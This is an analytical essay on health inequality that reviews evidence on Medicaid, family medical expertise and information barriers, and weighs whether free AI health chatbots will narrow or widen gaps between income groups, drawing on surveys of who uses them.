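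Wyse and Meyer (2023), in *Saved by Medicaid*, studied about 37 million adults with low incomes who were aged 19 to 59 in 2010. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose the method that gave the most striking result. Medicaid expansion raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and lowered the death rate by 2.5% (confidence interval 0.4% to 4.4%). If only new enrollees benefited, their risk of death fell by about 21% (confidence interval 4% to 38%). When people with disabilities are included, the death rate fell by only 1.3%, which chance could more easily explain, though many disabled people already had Medicaid before the expansion.

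A 21% lower risk of death is a large benefit for the people who enrol, but enrolling every uninsured American would close only about 5% to 20% of the gap in death rates between the richest and poorest fifths, according to *Medicaid’s Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the same research.

These two studies compare states, and a state that expanded Medicaid may have differed from its neighbours in other ways. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) used random assignment instead. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, wrote to 3.9 million households that had paid a penalty for having no insurance, while a randomly chosen group of similar households got no letter. The letters explained the penalty, the cost of plans and how to enrol. According to *Does Having Health Insurance Coverage Reduce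 Mortality?*, a summary by the health research foundation NIHCM, uninsured people who received a letter were 1.1 percentage points more likely to get coverage in the next two years. Among those aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death for every 1,587 people sent a letter. Goldin and colleagues found no effect on deaths among younger adults.

This is good evidence that insurance reduces deaths, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many it prevents. So few people enrolled because of a letter that the estimated effect on each of them is enormous. Wyse and Meyer calculated that it amounts to a 122% fall in the risk of death, which is impossible. The lower end of the confidence interval, a 28% fall, is easier to believe and lies within the range of their own results.

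A lack of information also explains part of the coverage gap, since a single letter led some people to enrol. But the letter reminded them of the penalty too, which the federal government no longer charges, and only about 1 in 100 recipients gained coverage because of the letter.

### Why the Oregon results do not contradict the mortality studies

The Bulwark's *One Big Deadly Bill* reports that two critics of government health care, Brian Blase and Michael Cannon, argue that the Oregon lottery is the best evidence available because it was random, and that it did not show that Medicaid saves lives. Wyse and Meyer reply that Oregon had only about 70 deaths among 9,000 new enrollees, so a 21% fall in the risk of death would mean fewer than 20 deaths prevented, an effect that chance could easily hide. The Oregon researchers estimated a 16% fall, but their confidence interval included large changes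 in either direction.

The same problem affects the blood tests and blood pressure readings. Only about 5% of the Oregon participants had blood sugar in the diabetic range, so even effective treatment could barely change the average. Medicaid raised the use of diabetes medicine by 5.4 percentage points, and the usual medicines lower glycated haemoglobin (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) by about one percentage point in the people who take them. From these figures, Baicker and colleagues calculated an expected fall of about 0.05 points across all participants. The confidence interval for the measured change ran from a fall of 0.09 points to a rise of 0.11, so the expected benefit was well within it.

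The Oregon and RAND experiments also found similar effects on blood pressure. Free care in the RAND experiment lowered average diastolic pressure by 0.8 mm Hg, a statistically significant change. Medicaid in Oregon lowered it by an estimated 0.81 mm Hg, but that estimate was not statistically significant. The two experiments compared different things, since everyone in RAND's had some insurance, but the Oregon result looks more like an imprecise measurement of a small effect than like evidence of no effect.

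How long people have coverage and how old they are also matter. The Oregon participants who gained coverage had it for an average of 17 months and were mostly under 50. Miller and colleagues studied people close to retirement and found that the effect on deaths grew every year for four years.

Some of the tension remains. Baicker and colleagues combined blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other factors into a standard score that predicts ten-year risk of heart disease. Their data rule out a fall of more than 20% in this score, and of more than 10% among people already diagnosed with a condition such as diabetes or high blood pressure. If Medicaid reduces deaths by about a fifth, it probably does not do so mainly by improving these risk factors in the first two years. Faster treatment of heart attacks and infections or earlier detection of cancer, which the score does not measure, could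 explain the difference. Miller and colleagues' exploratory figures attribute about 38% of the fall in deaths from disease to heart and circulatory conditions, but they come from a much smaller sample. The causes of the fall are still uncertain, as the title of the Mercatus Center's *If Medicaid Expansion Saves Lives, We Still Don't Know How* suggests, but this is a weaker objection than evidence of no effect would be.

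### Wealth

Insurance lowers the price of care without making anyone much richer. In *Wealth, Health, and Child Development*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2016) tested whether money itself improves health, using Swedish records to compare lottery players who won large sums with players who had the same chance of winning but won less or nothing. The extra wealth had no detectable effect on adults' deaths or use of health care, apart from a possible small drop in the use of mental health medicines. The researchers could rule out an effect on ten-year mortality even one-sixth as large as the ordinary association between wealth and mortality in Sweden.

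This result may not apply to an uninsured American who cannot afford insulin, because Swedes pay little for care and the winners had no large price barrier to remove. A prize in adulthood also cannot undo a poor childhood or change the education a person has already had. But the result does suggest that when care is cheap for everyone, much of the remaining gap in health comes from something other than people's current wealth. Unequal medical knowledge is one possible cause.

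### A doctor in the family

Medical expertise in the family is the closest precedent for a free AI adviser, because a relative who is a doctor answers questions at any hour, knows the patient and charges nothing. Studies of the effects of having such expertise in the family have conflicting results.

The most encouraging results come from Sweden, where medical schools admitted some applicants by lottery, so chance determined whether their families gained a doctor. Chen, Persson and Polyakova (2022) used these lotteries in *The Roots of Health Inequality and the Value of Intrafamily Expertise*, and also followed families before and after a relative trained as a doctor. Having a doctor in the family led people to take more preventive steps, improved their physical health and lengthened their lives. The researchers calculated that extending the same benefits to every Swede would close 18% of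 the gap in mortality between income groups. That is near the top of Wyse and Meyer's range for insuring every American, although the two health systems are very different.

Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2022) found nearly the opposite in *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?* They studied the parents of almost 22,000 people who entered lotteries for places at Dutch medical schools. Having a child who became a doctor made little difference to parents' use of health care or their risk of death.

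*Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2021) compares doctors who were patients in the American military's health system with other, similar patients. Doctors should know more than a patient could learn from any relative, but they were only slightly better at getting recommended care and avoiding care of little value, and not on every measure.

Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, examined whether Swedish patients followed 63 guidelines on the use of medicines. Patients without a doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time, and the rate for doctors and their close relatives was 3.8 percentage points lower. Lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the main reason patients don't follow guidelines.

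Differences between countries cannot explain the disagreement, because the most encouraging study and the one on guidelines both used Swedish records. Random assignment alone cannot explain it either, because the Swedish and Dutch researchers both used admission lotteries. But the Swedish lotteries were too recent to reveal much about deaths, so the Swedish finding on survival depends mainly on following families before and after a relative qualified, which is less reliable than a lottery. The Dutch finding on deaths comes directly from the lotteries, so it deserves more weight.

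Differences in what the researchers measured explain more, since following guidelines and being healthy are different outcomes. A doctor's relative may get vaccinated and take heart medicine, yet skip a drug that the doctor thinks unnecessary in that case, so both Swedish results could be correct. Studies of overtreatment offer a parallel. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial of a chatbot at a Chinese hospital, reviews a study in which actors posed as patients. Those who showed that they knew about antibiotics got fewer unnecessary prescriptions from Chinese doctors, but also less courteous treatment. Knowledge may do more to help patients avoid poor care than to help them follow good advice.

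Patients' existing care also matters, because their own knowledge can add little when the doctor's decision is already sound. The American doctors and the patients they were compared with used the same health system, and professionals already made most of the decisions for both groups. The Dutch parents also had good insurance, and many of these parents could probably find good advice without having a child who was a doctor, since medical students in most countries come disproportionately from educated families.

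Besides giving information, a doctor in the family may notice that someone looks ill, insist on a check-up, phone a colleague or ask every week whether the tablets are finished. If these actions produced the Swedish gains, a source of information that only answers questions would achieve less. None of the four studies can separate the effect of a relative's knowledge from that of their persistence.

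These studies also provide the least evidence about people without a doctor, the group that matters most here, because they were done in countries or programmes that gave nearly everyone a doctor. Someone without a doctor has more to learn from an adviser than a Dutch parent does, but may be less able to act on the advice.

### Barriers that information can and cannot lower

Some people miss a serious symptom or fail to claim insurance they qualify for because they lack information, but information often works better with practical help. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, ran an experiment with 30,000 older Americans who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those told that they probably qualified and 18% of those also offered help with the application. The experiment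 did not test enrolment in health insurance, but Medicaid applications involve similar paperwork.

People may not collect even free, valuable information when it is inconvenient to get. Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, tested people for HIV in rural Malawi and randomly varied how far they had to travel for the result and whether they received a small payment for collecting it. Only 34% of those offered no payment collected their result. Even the smallest payment roughly doubled that share, and people who had farther to travel were less likely to go. A phone can remove the journey when people need a message, but not when they need a blood test, an X-ray or a vaccine.

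Lack of paid time off is a separate obstacle. *Cancer Screening after the Adoption of Paid-Sick-Leave Mandates* (Callison, Pesko and colleagues, 2023) compared American workers in places that began to require paid sick leave with workers elsewhere. Screening for bowel and breast cancer rose by roughly one to two percentage points under the mandates. The effect is small partly because many of these workers already had paid leave. A chatbot can save a worker a trip by answering a question at night, but the worker still has to go to a clinic during its opening hours for a mammogram.

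A shortage of staff is harder to classify, because it can mean too few health workers or too little skill among them. *When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* (Okeke, 2023) reports an experiment in Nigeria that separated the two. Some communities, chosen at random, received a doctor for a year at a health centre that previously had only mid-level health workers. These clinicians have about three years' training and do much of a doctor's work where doctors are scarce. Other communities received an extra mid-level worker, and a third group received no extra staff. Infant deaths fell in the communities that got a doctor but not in those that got another mid-level worker, so the lack of skill seems to have mattered more than the lack of workers. Software that advises health workers might supply some of that skill.

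## Why AI might narrow the gaps and why it might widen them

A free AI health adviser can leave poor people better off and still widen the gap between them and the rich. Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on how many people in each group use the adviser, how much each user gains, and whether anyone loses other care because of it.

### How a tool changes a gap

A group's average gain from a tool is

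gain = (take-up × benefit per user) − care displaced

Take-up is the share of people offered the tool, or able to use it, who use it. Benefit per user is the average change in care or health among users, compared with what would have happened had they not used it. Care displaced is care that the group loses because the tool exists, for instance when a clinic cuts its opening hours because patients can ask a chatbot. People who never use the tool can lose care this way. A good trial's estimate of benefit per user already includes the effect of users skipping visits because a chatbot reassured them, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

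Suppose that 20% of poor people and 35% of rich people use a chatbot, and that it doesn't replace any other care. The absolute gap between the two groups will narrow only if poor users benefit, on average, more than 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75 times as much as rich users. If they benefit less than that, the gap will widen.

The relative gap is harder to narrow. Suppose that before the chatbot was available, 20% of the poor and 5% of the rich went without needed care, a ratio of 4. The ratio falls only if unmet need falls by a larger proportion among the poor, so each poor user must gain more than 1.75 × 4 = 7 times as much as each rich user. In the table, using the chatbot lowers a rich person's chance of going without care by 2 percentage points, and the benefit to poor users varies.

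| Benefit per poor user | Care displaced among the poor | Unmet need, poor | Unmet need, rich | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | – | 20.0% | 5.0% | 15.0 points | 4.0 |
| 3 points | None | 19.4% | 4.3% | 15.1 points | 4.5 |
| 5 points | None | 19.0% | 4.3% | 14.7 points | 4.4 |
| 5 points | 0.5 points | 19.5% | 4.3% | 15.2 points | 4.5 |
| 16 points | None | 16.8% | 4.3% | 12.5 points | 3.9 |

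The poor are better off than before in every case. But if just five poor people in every thousand lose care they would otherwise have had, the absolute gap widens instead of narrowing. The ratio narrows only in the last row, where poor users end up with less unmet need than the rich had at the start. A chatbot alone is unlikely to reduce unmet need that much, because price causes so much of it.

Poor users have more to gain. If users resemble the rest of their group, a rich user in this example can gain up to 5 points and a poor user up to 20.

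### The case for narrowing

A chatbot is a substitute if it stands in for care that a person lacks. Someone whose GP answers messages within a day gains little from also asking a chatbot, but someone with no doctor may get a sound answer where they would otherwise have guessed. If people mostly use chatbots this way, the benefit per user will be largest among those with the least care, and could easily be more than 1.75 times the benefit to those with good access.

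Supply also limits chatbots less than it limits doctors. An hour a doctor spends with one patient is unavailable to others, so doctors' time tends to go to people who can pay, travel or wait. One person's conversation with a chatbot barely reduces what is available to everyone else.

*Using large language models to promote health equity* (Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2024) argues that LLMs can give accurate and understandable answers to people who cannot easily reach or afford a provider. A search engine can only direct people to existing web pages, whereas an LLM can draw on several sources to answer a patient's own question, in the patient's language if necessary. It can also put a diagnostic report into plain words. Pierson and colleagues think that researchers have neglected such uses. In a sample of papers published up to October 2023, they judged 33 to be about language models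 and equity, and 28 of those dealt with harms. The literature's pessimism may therefore partly reflect which questions researchers chose to ask.

Chatbots are also available at night. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours. This is weaker evidence of unmet need than it seems, because a clinic open nine hours a day on weekdays is closed for about 60% of the hours when most people are awake. Questions spread evenly over waking hours would therefore produce a figure almost as high.

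Some people avoid doctors because they expect prejudice. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues, 2024) suggests that members of stigmatised groups might be more willing to seek care through AI, because they would worry less about how their identity affects their treatment. The paper cites research showing that such patients are less likely to trust doctors they see as outsiders, but that research does not show that they would trust a chatbot more.

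Critics reply that people without a doctor still have other sources of advice, including pharmacists, relatives and the web. Matthes, Reinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information*, surveyed 1,990 people in Austria, Denmark, France and Serbia in September 2024. On a scale from 1 (never used) to 7 (used very often), search engines averaged 4.57 and generative AI averaged 2.08, the lowest of any source. Many more people have probably taken up chatbots since then, but a web search is still a fairer comparison than no advice. By that comparison, the benefit per user is only how much better a chatbot's answer is than what the person would have found anyway.

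Another objection is that the free service may be worse than the paid one. *Development of an Equity-Centered Sociotechnical Architecture for Generative AI Integration* warns that poorer people will have to rely on older models that make more mistakes, while others pay for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and free chatbots have since overtaken them. Paid versions still give richer users an advantage, which can widen the gap, but they do not reduce what poorer users get from the free ones.

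Language is a more serious problem because poor answers in some languages can do more harm than good. *Health information for all* (2024), an analysis in the BMJ, argues that although LLMs could widen access to health information, they may deepen the divide in low- and middle-income countries. It reports that most LLMs performed badly in languages with little digital text to train on. When a user asked GPT-3.5 in Vietnamese about the symptoms of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, it described Parkinson's disease instead. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so this example is weak evidence about current chatbots. But LLMs may still deepen the divide in any language they handle less well, because people who speak only that language often have the fewest doctors too.

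If the argument that AI will narrow the gaps is right, people without a regular doctor should gain more from a chatbot than people who have one, even when the comparison group can search the web.

### The case for widening

A chatbot complements medical care if it works best for people who already have access to that care. Suppose two people ask a chatbot about tightness in the chest when they climb stairs, and both learn that they should see a doctor this week. One messages a GP and has an ECG two days later. The other has no insurance, waits to see whether it gets worse, and gains nothing from the advice.

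People may also get different answers because they ask differently. Uddin, Feng and Xu (2025), in *Health Communication on the Internet*, argue that the quality of a reply depends on how precisely the user describes the problem, and that people with low health literacy are less able to spot mistakes in the reply. A user who leaves out the medicine they take, or doesn't know its name, may get advice that doesn't suit them.

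Poor people may also lack the power to act on what they know. Link and Phelan (1995), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, give the example of very poor women who turn to prostitution to survive. These women may know exactly how HIV spreads and still be unable to refuse a client who won't use a condom. Link and Phelan also doubt that telling poor people about healthy diets will do much while money and other circumstances shape what they eat.

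The third part of the argument is that a regular doctor may catch a chatbot's error at follow-up, and patients without one lack that check. Barnhart and colleagues argue that chatbots could widen disparities by seeming to meet needs without addressing the causes of poor access, and that chatbots should complement human care, not replace it.

AI tools that learn from records of who received treatment, including those that hospitals and insurers use, can also underestimate the needs of people who have had poor access to care. Capraro and colleagues describe an algorithm, older than current chatbots, that helped allocate extra health care in the United States. It used the cost of patients' past care to estimate their needs, and so favoured White patients over Black patients with the same health risk. The bias disappeared when researchers changed the criterion from cost to health.

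Capraro and colleagues also warn that insurers might use AI to predict illness more accurately and charge high-risk people more. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act forbids such pricing in its marketplaces, so the danger is greater where rules are looser. They add that better prediction might let insurers reach uninsured people.

Users need less skill in asking questions if a chatbot asks for missing details itself, as a doctor would. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* points out that generative AI can rewrite health material at a lower reading level, and that people who face barriers to care are more likely than others to use it for health information. Matthes and colleagues found that health literacy did not predict whether people intended to use generative AI for health questions, but having the necessary skills and equipment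 predicted it slightly. Their findings concern whether people intend to use a chatbot and don't show how much each user would benefit.

A chatbot that fills in forms might also provide some of the practical help that raised enrolment in the food assistance experiment, although a person on the phone may be better at getting someone to finish the application. Help with forms would not help someone who qualifies for no programme and cannot pay for an operation.

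A chatbot may replace a visit about a mild rash, but it complements other care for someone adjusting insulin, who also needs a prescription, test strips and a clinician who can change the dose. If the case for widening is right, richer and poorer people who ask the same question and get equally good answers should still differ in what they do next, with the largest differences when the advice leads to a test, a prescription or a procedure.

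### Older theories of why gaps persist

The case for widening has a long history in medicine and sociology. In *The inverse care law* (1971), Julian Tudor Hart, a GP in a Welsh mining village, proposed that good medical care tends to be least available where people need it most, and that this pattern is stronger where market forces have more influence on care. His evidence included British statistics on illness and death going back to the 1930s. *A Review of the Literature*, which asks whether the law still applies, traces part of the idea to the social policy researcher Richard Titmuss, who had observed that higher-income groups made better use of the health service and saw specialists more often.

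The inverse care law summarizes observed patterns, and Tudor Hart did not test it by experiment. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* extends it to AI, describing a "digital inverse care law" under which the people with the greatest needs have only the weaker versions of a chatbot. The extension is only partly convincing. A doctor who moves to a rich suburb leaves fewer doctors for a mining village, whereas a chatbot can serve both. The law applies much better to the appointments, tests and operations that a chatbot may recommend.

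Link and Phelan tried to explain why the association between social position and health survives even when its apparent causes disappear. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that class differences in disease had ended in the United States because sanitation, immunisation and living standards had improved for everyone. But *Health Inequality, Education and Medical Innovation* (Glied and Lleras-Muney, 2003) cites figures in which the death rate of white American men who had attended college fell from 5.7 to 2.8 per 1,000 between 1960 and 1986, while the rate for men who had not finished high school fell only from 9 to 7.6. The absolute gap grew from 3.3 to 4.8 deaths per 1,000, and the ratio from about 1.6 to 2.7.

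Link and Phelan argue that social position is a "fundamental cause" of disease because money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections help people avoid whatever the main dangers to health are at the time. Smoking is their best example. Before the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more. The difference emerged as knowledge of the dangers spread, because people of higher status became less likely to start and more likely to quit.

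In Link and Phelan's theory, the gap persists because new diseases, treatments and knowledge keep appearing. Without them, it would shrink as each old cause was dealt with. Generative AI is a large change, so the theory implies that people with more resources will find better ways to use it. But knowledge is one of those resources, and a chatbot that gave everyone competent advice would make access to it more equal. Money, power and connections would remain unequal, and the Swedish and Dutch studies of doctors' relatives reach different conclusions about how much medical knowledge alone helps.

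Link and Phelan's evidence is mostly historical, and their theory is hard to refute because it allows a new cause to replace any old one. But they point out that when researchers assign people to a diet, they remove the circumstances that normally decide who follows it, so the diet may fail outside the experiment. A trial that gives every participant a working chatbot likewise measures the benefit per user but removes most of the differences in take-up.

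A related theory concerns information alone. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970), in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, proposed that when the media cover a subject more, people of higher status learn about it faster, so the knowledge gap grows. They used education to measure status. In American polls, the share of college-educated people who believed that humans would reach the moon rose from under 20% in 1949 to over 80% in 1965. Among people with only a grade-school education, it reached 38%.

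Tichenor and colleagues also looked at what happened when news stopped. In 1959 another researcher gave an 11-question test on current events in a town whose newspapers had been on strike for a week, and in a nearby town with a newspaper. College-educated people outscored those with a high-school education by 0.44 questions in the strike town and by 1.08 in the other. Tichenor and colleagues treated this result as tentative, because nobody had tested either town before the strike and the town with a newspaper was generally better off.

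In their own experiment, they asked 600 people in Minneapolis and St Paul to read science articles from newspapers and recall them. Education was more closely related to understanding when the topic had already been widely publicized, but some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For medical topics, publicity made the most difference to people with a medium level of education.

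Two features of the theory limit how far it applies to chatbots. Tichenor and colleagues meant it for news of general interest, and did not expect it to hold for subjects that matter mainly to a particular audience. Someone with a lump in the neck has a strong reason to learn about it, whatever their schooling. Tichenor and colleagues also thought television, which people watched regardless of education, might spread knowledge more evenly than newspapers did. A chatbot that talks and listens requires less reading than a newspaper, but unlike television it requires the user to ask a question.

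### Whether the poor catch up

Some researchers expect the widening to be temporary. In *Explaining trends in inequities*, Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000) used studies of child health in Brazil to propose the inverse equity hypothesis, that new health programmes reach better-off people first and the poor later. Under this hypothesis, the gap grows until better-off people have little left to gain, and then starts to narrow as the poor catch up.

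Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis*, using data on births in health facilities from 286 national surveys in 89 low- and middle-income countries. The absolute gap between wealth groups was widest when about half of a country's births took place in a facility. This is partly arithmetic, since groups cannot differ when nobody or everybody uses a service. The change in which group stood apart is more informative. Where few women gave birth in a facility, the richest fifth were far ahead of everyone else, but once the national share passed 60%, the poorest fifth usually lagged behind everyone else.

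If chatbots follow the same course, a widening gap in their early years would be weak evidence that the gap is permanent. But AI models improve every few months, whereas a birth in a clinic is much the same service from one year to the next, so richer users may never reach a ceiling that lets the others catch up.

Glied and Lleras-Muney's model deals with this case. It assumes that medical technology improves at a steady rate, and that people with more schooling adopt each improvement sooner. The technology a person benefits from at a given time is

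A = T₀ × e^(λ(t − w))

Here T₀ is the starting level of technology, λ is the rate of progress, t is the time in years, and w is how many years the person lags behind the newest technology. Dividing one person's A by another's cancels T₀ and t, so the ratio is e^(λ × difference in lags).

Suppose that a well-educated person lags 4 years behind the best available medical technology and a less-educated person lags 10. If technology improves at 2% a year, the well-educated person is about 13% ahead, because e^(0.02 × 6) ≈ 1.13. At 5% a year the lead is about 35%, and with no progress it disappears. Faster innovation widens the gap unless the difference in lags shrinks. Generative AI could both speed up innovation and shrink that difference. If it doubled the rate of progress and halved the difference in lags, the relative gap would stay the same, although everyone would benefit from better technology.

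To test whether medical innovation widens health gaps, Glied and Lleras-Muney compared deaths by education across 55 diseases and 81 types of cancer. Education made a larger difference to survival where medicine had progressed faster, though not on every measure. Progress is hard to measure, and diseases differ in many other ways, so the results suggest but don't prove that innovation widened the gaps.

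The history of HIV treatment shows that new drugs can widen gaps in use between social groups, and that those gaps can then narrow. Social differences in the use of AZT, an early drug, largely disappeared within about two years, but a gap opened again when more powerful combinations of drugs arrived. In 1996, soon afterwards, 49% of college-educated Americans with HIV had used the combinations, compared with 22% of those who had not finished high school. By 1998 the shares were 79% and 65%, so the gap had fallen from 27 points to 14.

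These patients needed a prescription, so doctors and insurers helped decide who got the drugs. People can use a chatbot without going through either, so those with less education could catch up faster. But equal use does not guarantee equal benefit. Better-educated patients with HIV, for example, also followed their treatment more closely.

### Video visits, patient portals and health devices

The closest recent precedents for digital health advice are video visits and patient portals, the websites where patients read their test results and write to their doctors. Uddin and colleagues report that primary care patients in New York City with limited English and limited digital access used telemedicine proportionately less during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also report that 95% of American adults now have internet access. For most Americans, then, the remaining obstacles are more likely to be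 language, skill, or the cost and quality of their connection than having no connection.

*Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a review of research since the pandemic, found much stronger evidence on barriers to telehealth than on generative AI. Studies of generative AI rarely tracked patients' health outcomes. The review concludes that AI's effect on equity depends mostly on conditions such as internet access, support for other languages and whether anyone checks how well a tool works for different groups.

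Portals and video visits are designed to complement a clinician's care, so they do little for someone who has no doctor. Chatbots can be used without a clinician. Unequal use of portals and video visits is therefore a good guide to the problems of language and digital skill that chatbots share, but a poor guide to the effects of a tool that doesn't require a clinician.

People can buy watches and other devices that track health without going through a doctor, much as they can use chatbots. *The Emergence of Personalized Health Technology* says that high prices at first limited these devices to wealthy buyers, who also tended to be well educated and already interested in their health. It predicts that competition will lower prices, but a lower price doesn't give people the skill or motivation to use a device. Chatbots had a free version from the start, which avoided much of the price problem,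 but people may still lack the skill or motivation to use them.

### What researchers must measure

The competing arguments make different claims about the terms of the formula, and settling them requires the following measurements:

- **Take-up by income, education and insurance coverage.** This must cover use for health questions specifically, and distinguish free from paid versions.
- **Benefit per user in each group.** The comparison should be with what people would otherwise have done, which often means searching the web. Separate results for people with and without a regular doctor would test whether chatbots are substitutes or complements.
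- **Quality of the answers.** Researchers need to know whether people with the same illness get equally good advice when they describe it in different words or in another language.
- **What people do next.** Records of appointments, tests and prescriptions can reveal whether poorer users follow good advice less often, and interviews can establish whether cost, time or distrust is the reason.
- **Care displaced.** This includes services that clinics or insurers withdraw because a chatbot exists, which a trial that follows only the chatbot's users would miss.
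- **Unmet need in each group before and after.** Without the starting levels, nobody can calculate both the absolute and the relative gap.
- **Change over several years.** A single survey cannot distinguish a lasting gap from the early stage of one that later closes.

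## Who uses generative AI for health, and why

Some national surveys find that better-off Americans use AI for health questions more than poorer ones do, while others find little difference. People's reasons for using it vary more clearly with income, and poorer users are far more likely to say they asked a chatbot because they could not afford a doctor.

### How many people use it

Five national surveys between October 2025 and June 2026 found that between 25% and 34% of American adults use AI for health. NORC at the University of Chicago interviewed 1,096 adults in October 2025 (Burke-Garcia, 2025, *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*). Gallup and West Health surveyed more than 5,500 between late October and late December 2025 (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). KFF interviewed 1,343 between 24 February and 2 March 2026 (KFF,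 2026) and another 2,480 in May. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 in the last week of June (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

Two other surveys give much higher figures. One is a June 2025 online poll in Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools*, and the other is OpenAI's own survey in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

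| Source | Date of survey | What counts as use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | October to December 2025 | Has used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| Burke-Garcia | October 2025 | Has used AI for health information at least once | 27% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Uses AI for health at least once a month | 29% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | Used AI for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
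| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
| Verasight | June 2025 | Used an AI tool for health in the past year | 52% |
| OpenAI | Before January 2026 | Used AI tools for health in the past three months | 60% |

KFF and Verasight both asked about use in the past year, yet Verasight's figure is 20 points higher, even though its poll came eight months earlier and use has been growing. To test whether the name of the technology matters, Verasight asked a random half of its respondents about an "artificial intelligence tool" and the other half about a "large language model". In the first group, 52% had used one for health, and *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions* reports 49% for the second. The name made little difference, so the gap between the two polls probably comes from who answers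 them and how the rest of the question is worded.

People may also disagree about what counts as using AI. KFF found that 68% of adults had used a search engine to find health information in the past year, and many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the links. In Gallup's survey, 55% of recent users said they had used AI tools of this kind. Someone who reads such a summary without thinking of it as AI will answer "no" to most of these questions.

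The growth in people's use of AI for health information is clearer than the current level of use. In KFF surveys, the share of people who use AI to find health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, and the share who never do fell from 63% to 41%. According to NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, the largest increases have been among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

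### Income, education and insurance

Pew found the steepest differences in use by income and education. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income adults. The shares are 44% for people with a four-year degree, 34% for those with some college education, and 23% for those with a high-school education or less. NORC also found more use among people with higher incomes and more schooling.

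KFF's May poll found much smaller differences by income and education. KFF writes in its summary that AI use is more common among people with higher incomes or more education, but in the detailed results, about three in ten people in every income and education group use AI for health at least monthly.

The questions may explain part of the difference. KFF asked how often people use AI for health, while Pew asked chatbot users whether they "ever" use one for each of eight purposes. People with more schooling may be more likely to have tried a chatbot for at least one of these purposes without being much more likely to use one for health every month. Two of Pew's purposes, understanding lab results and learning more about a doctor's diagnosis, also apply mainly to people who are already getting care. The income groups differ too, since KFF's top group starts at $90,000 a year and includes about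 a third of adults, whereas Pew's upper tier starts at about twice the national median. But the income cutoffs have little bearing on the education results, where the two surveys used similar groups, so some of the disagreement remains unexplained.

The choice between these figures affects how much AI would have to help poorer users to narrow the gap. With Pew's income figures, and if chatbots displace no other care, poorer users would have to benefit about 1.7 times as much as richer users (48 / 28) for the absolute gap to narrow. If both groups use chatbots at the same rate, as KFF's detailed results suggest, poorer users would only have to benefit slightly more than richer users.

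Age complicates the relationship between income and chatbot use. Retired people and young adults both often have low incomes, but retired people seldom use chatbots, while young adults use them most. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over. Pew also found more use among Hispanic adults (39%) and Black adults (35%) than among White adults (29%), although Hispanic and Black Americans have lower incomes on average. Comparing income groups within each age group would reveal more about access than any of the published totals.

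In KFF's March poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults. The poll found no significant difference between the two groups for physical health. For mental and physical health combined, the shares are 40% of uninsured adults and 31% of insured adults, according to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*.

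Uninsured people made up 12% of KFF's weighted March sample, which suggests about 160 respondents. In a group that small, chance alone could produce a gap of about 9 points, so the combined difference is at the edge of what the poll can detect, and the poll could have missed a modest difference in use for physical health. The 16-point difference in use for mental health is less likely to be due to chance.

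Age probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Uninsured adults are younger on average, and young adults use AI for mental health more than older ones do. But even if every uninsured respondent had been under 30, the rate for that age group would predict only 28%, and many uninsured people are older. A more likely explanation is that talking is much of the treatment in mental health care, and a chatbot can offer a conversation to someone who cannot pay for a therapist. Among all adults, 9% told KFF they had talked through personal mental health concerns with AI as they might with a companion.

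### Why people use it

Speed is the most common reason for using AI for health at every income level. In KFF's March poll, 65% of people who had used it this way said wanting quick information or support was a major reason, and 41% said they wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Only 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

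Among users with household incomes under $40,000, however, 32% gave the cost of a provider as a major reason. This group probably contained only about 150 people, so the true share could be from about 24% to 40%. Gallup's much larger survey found a sharper contrast between income groups. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 32% of those with household incomes below $24,000 said they had done so because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

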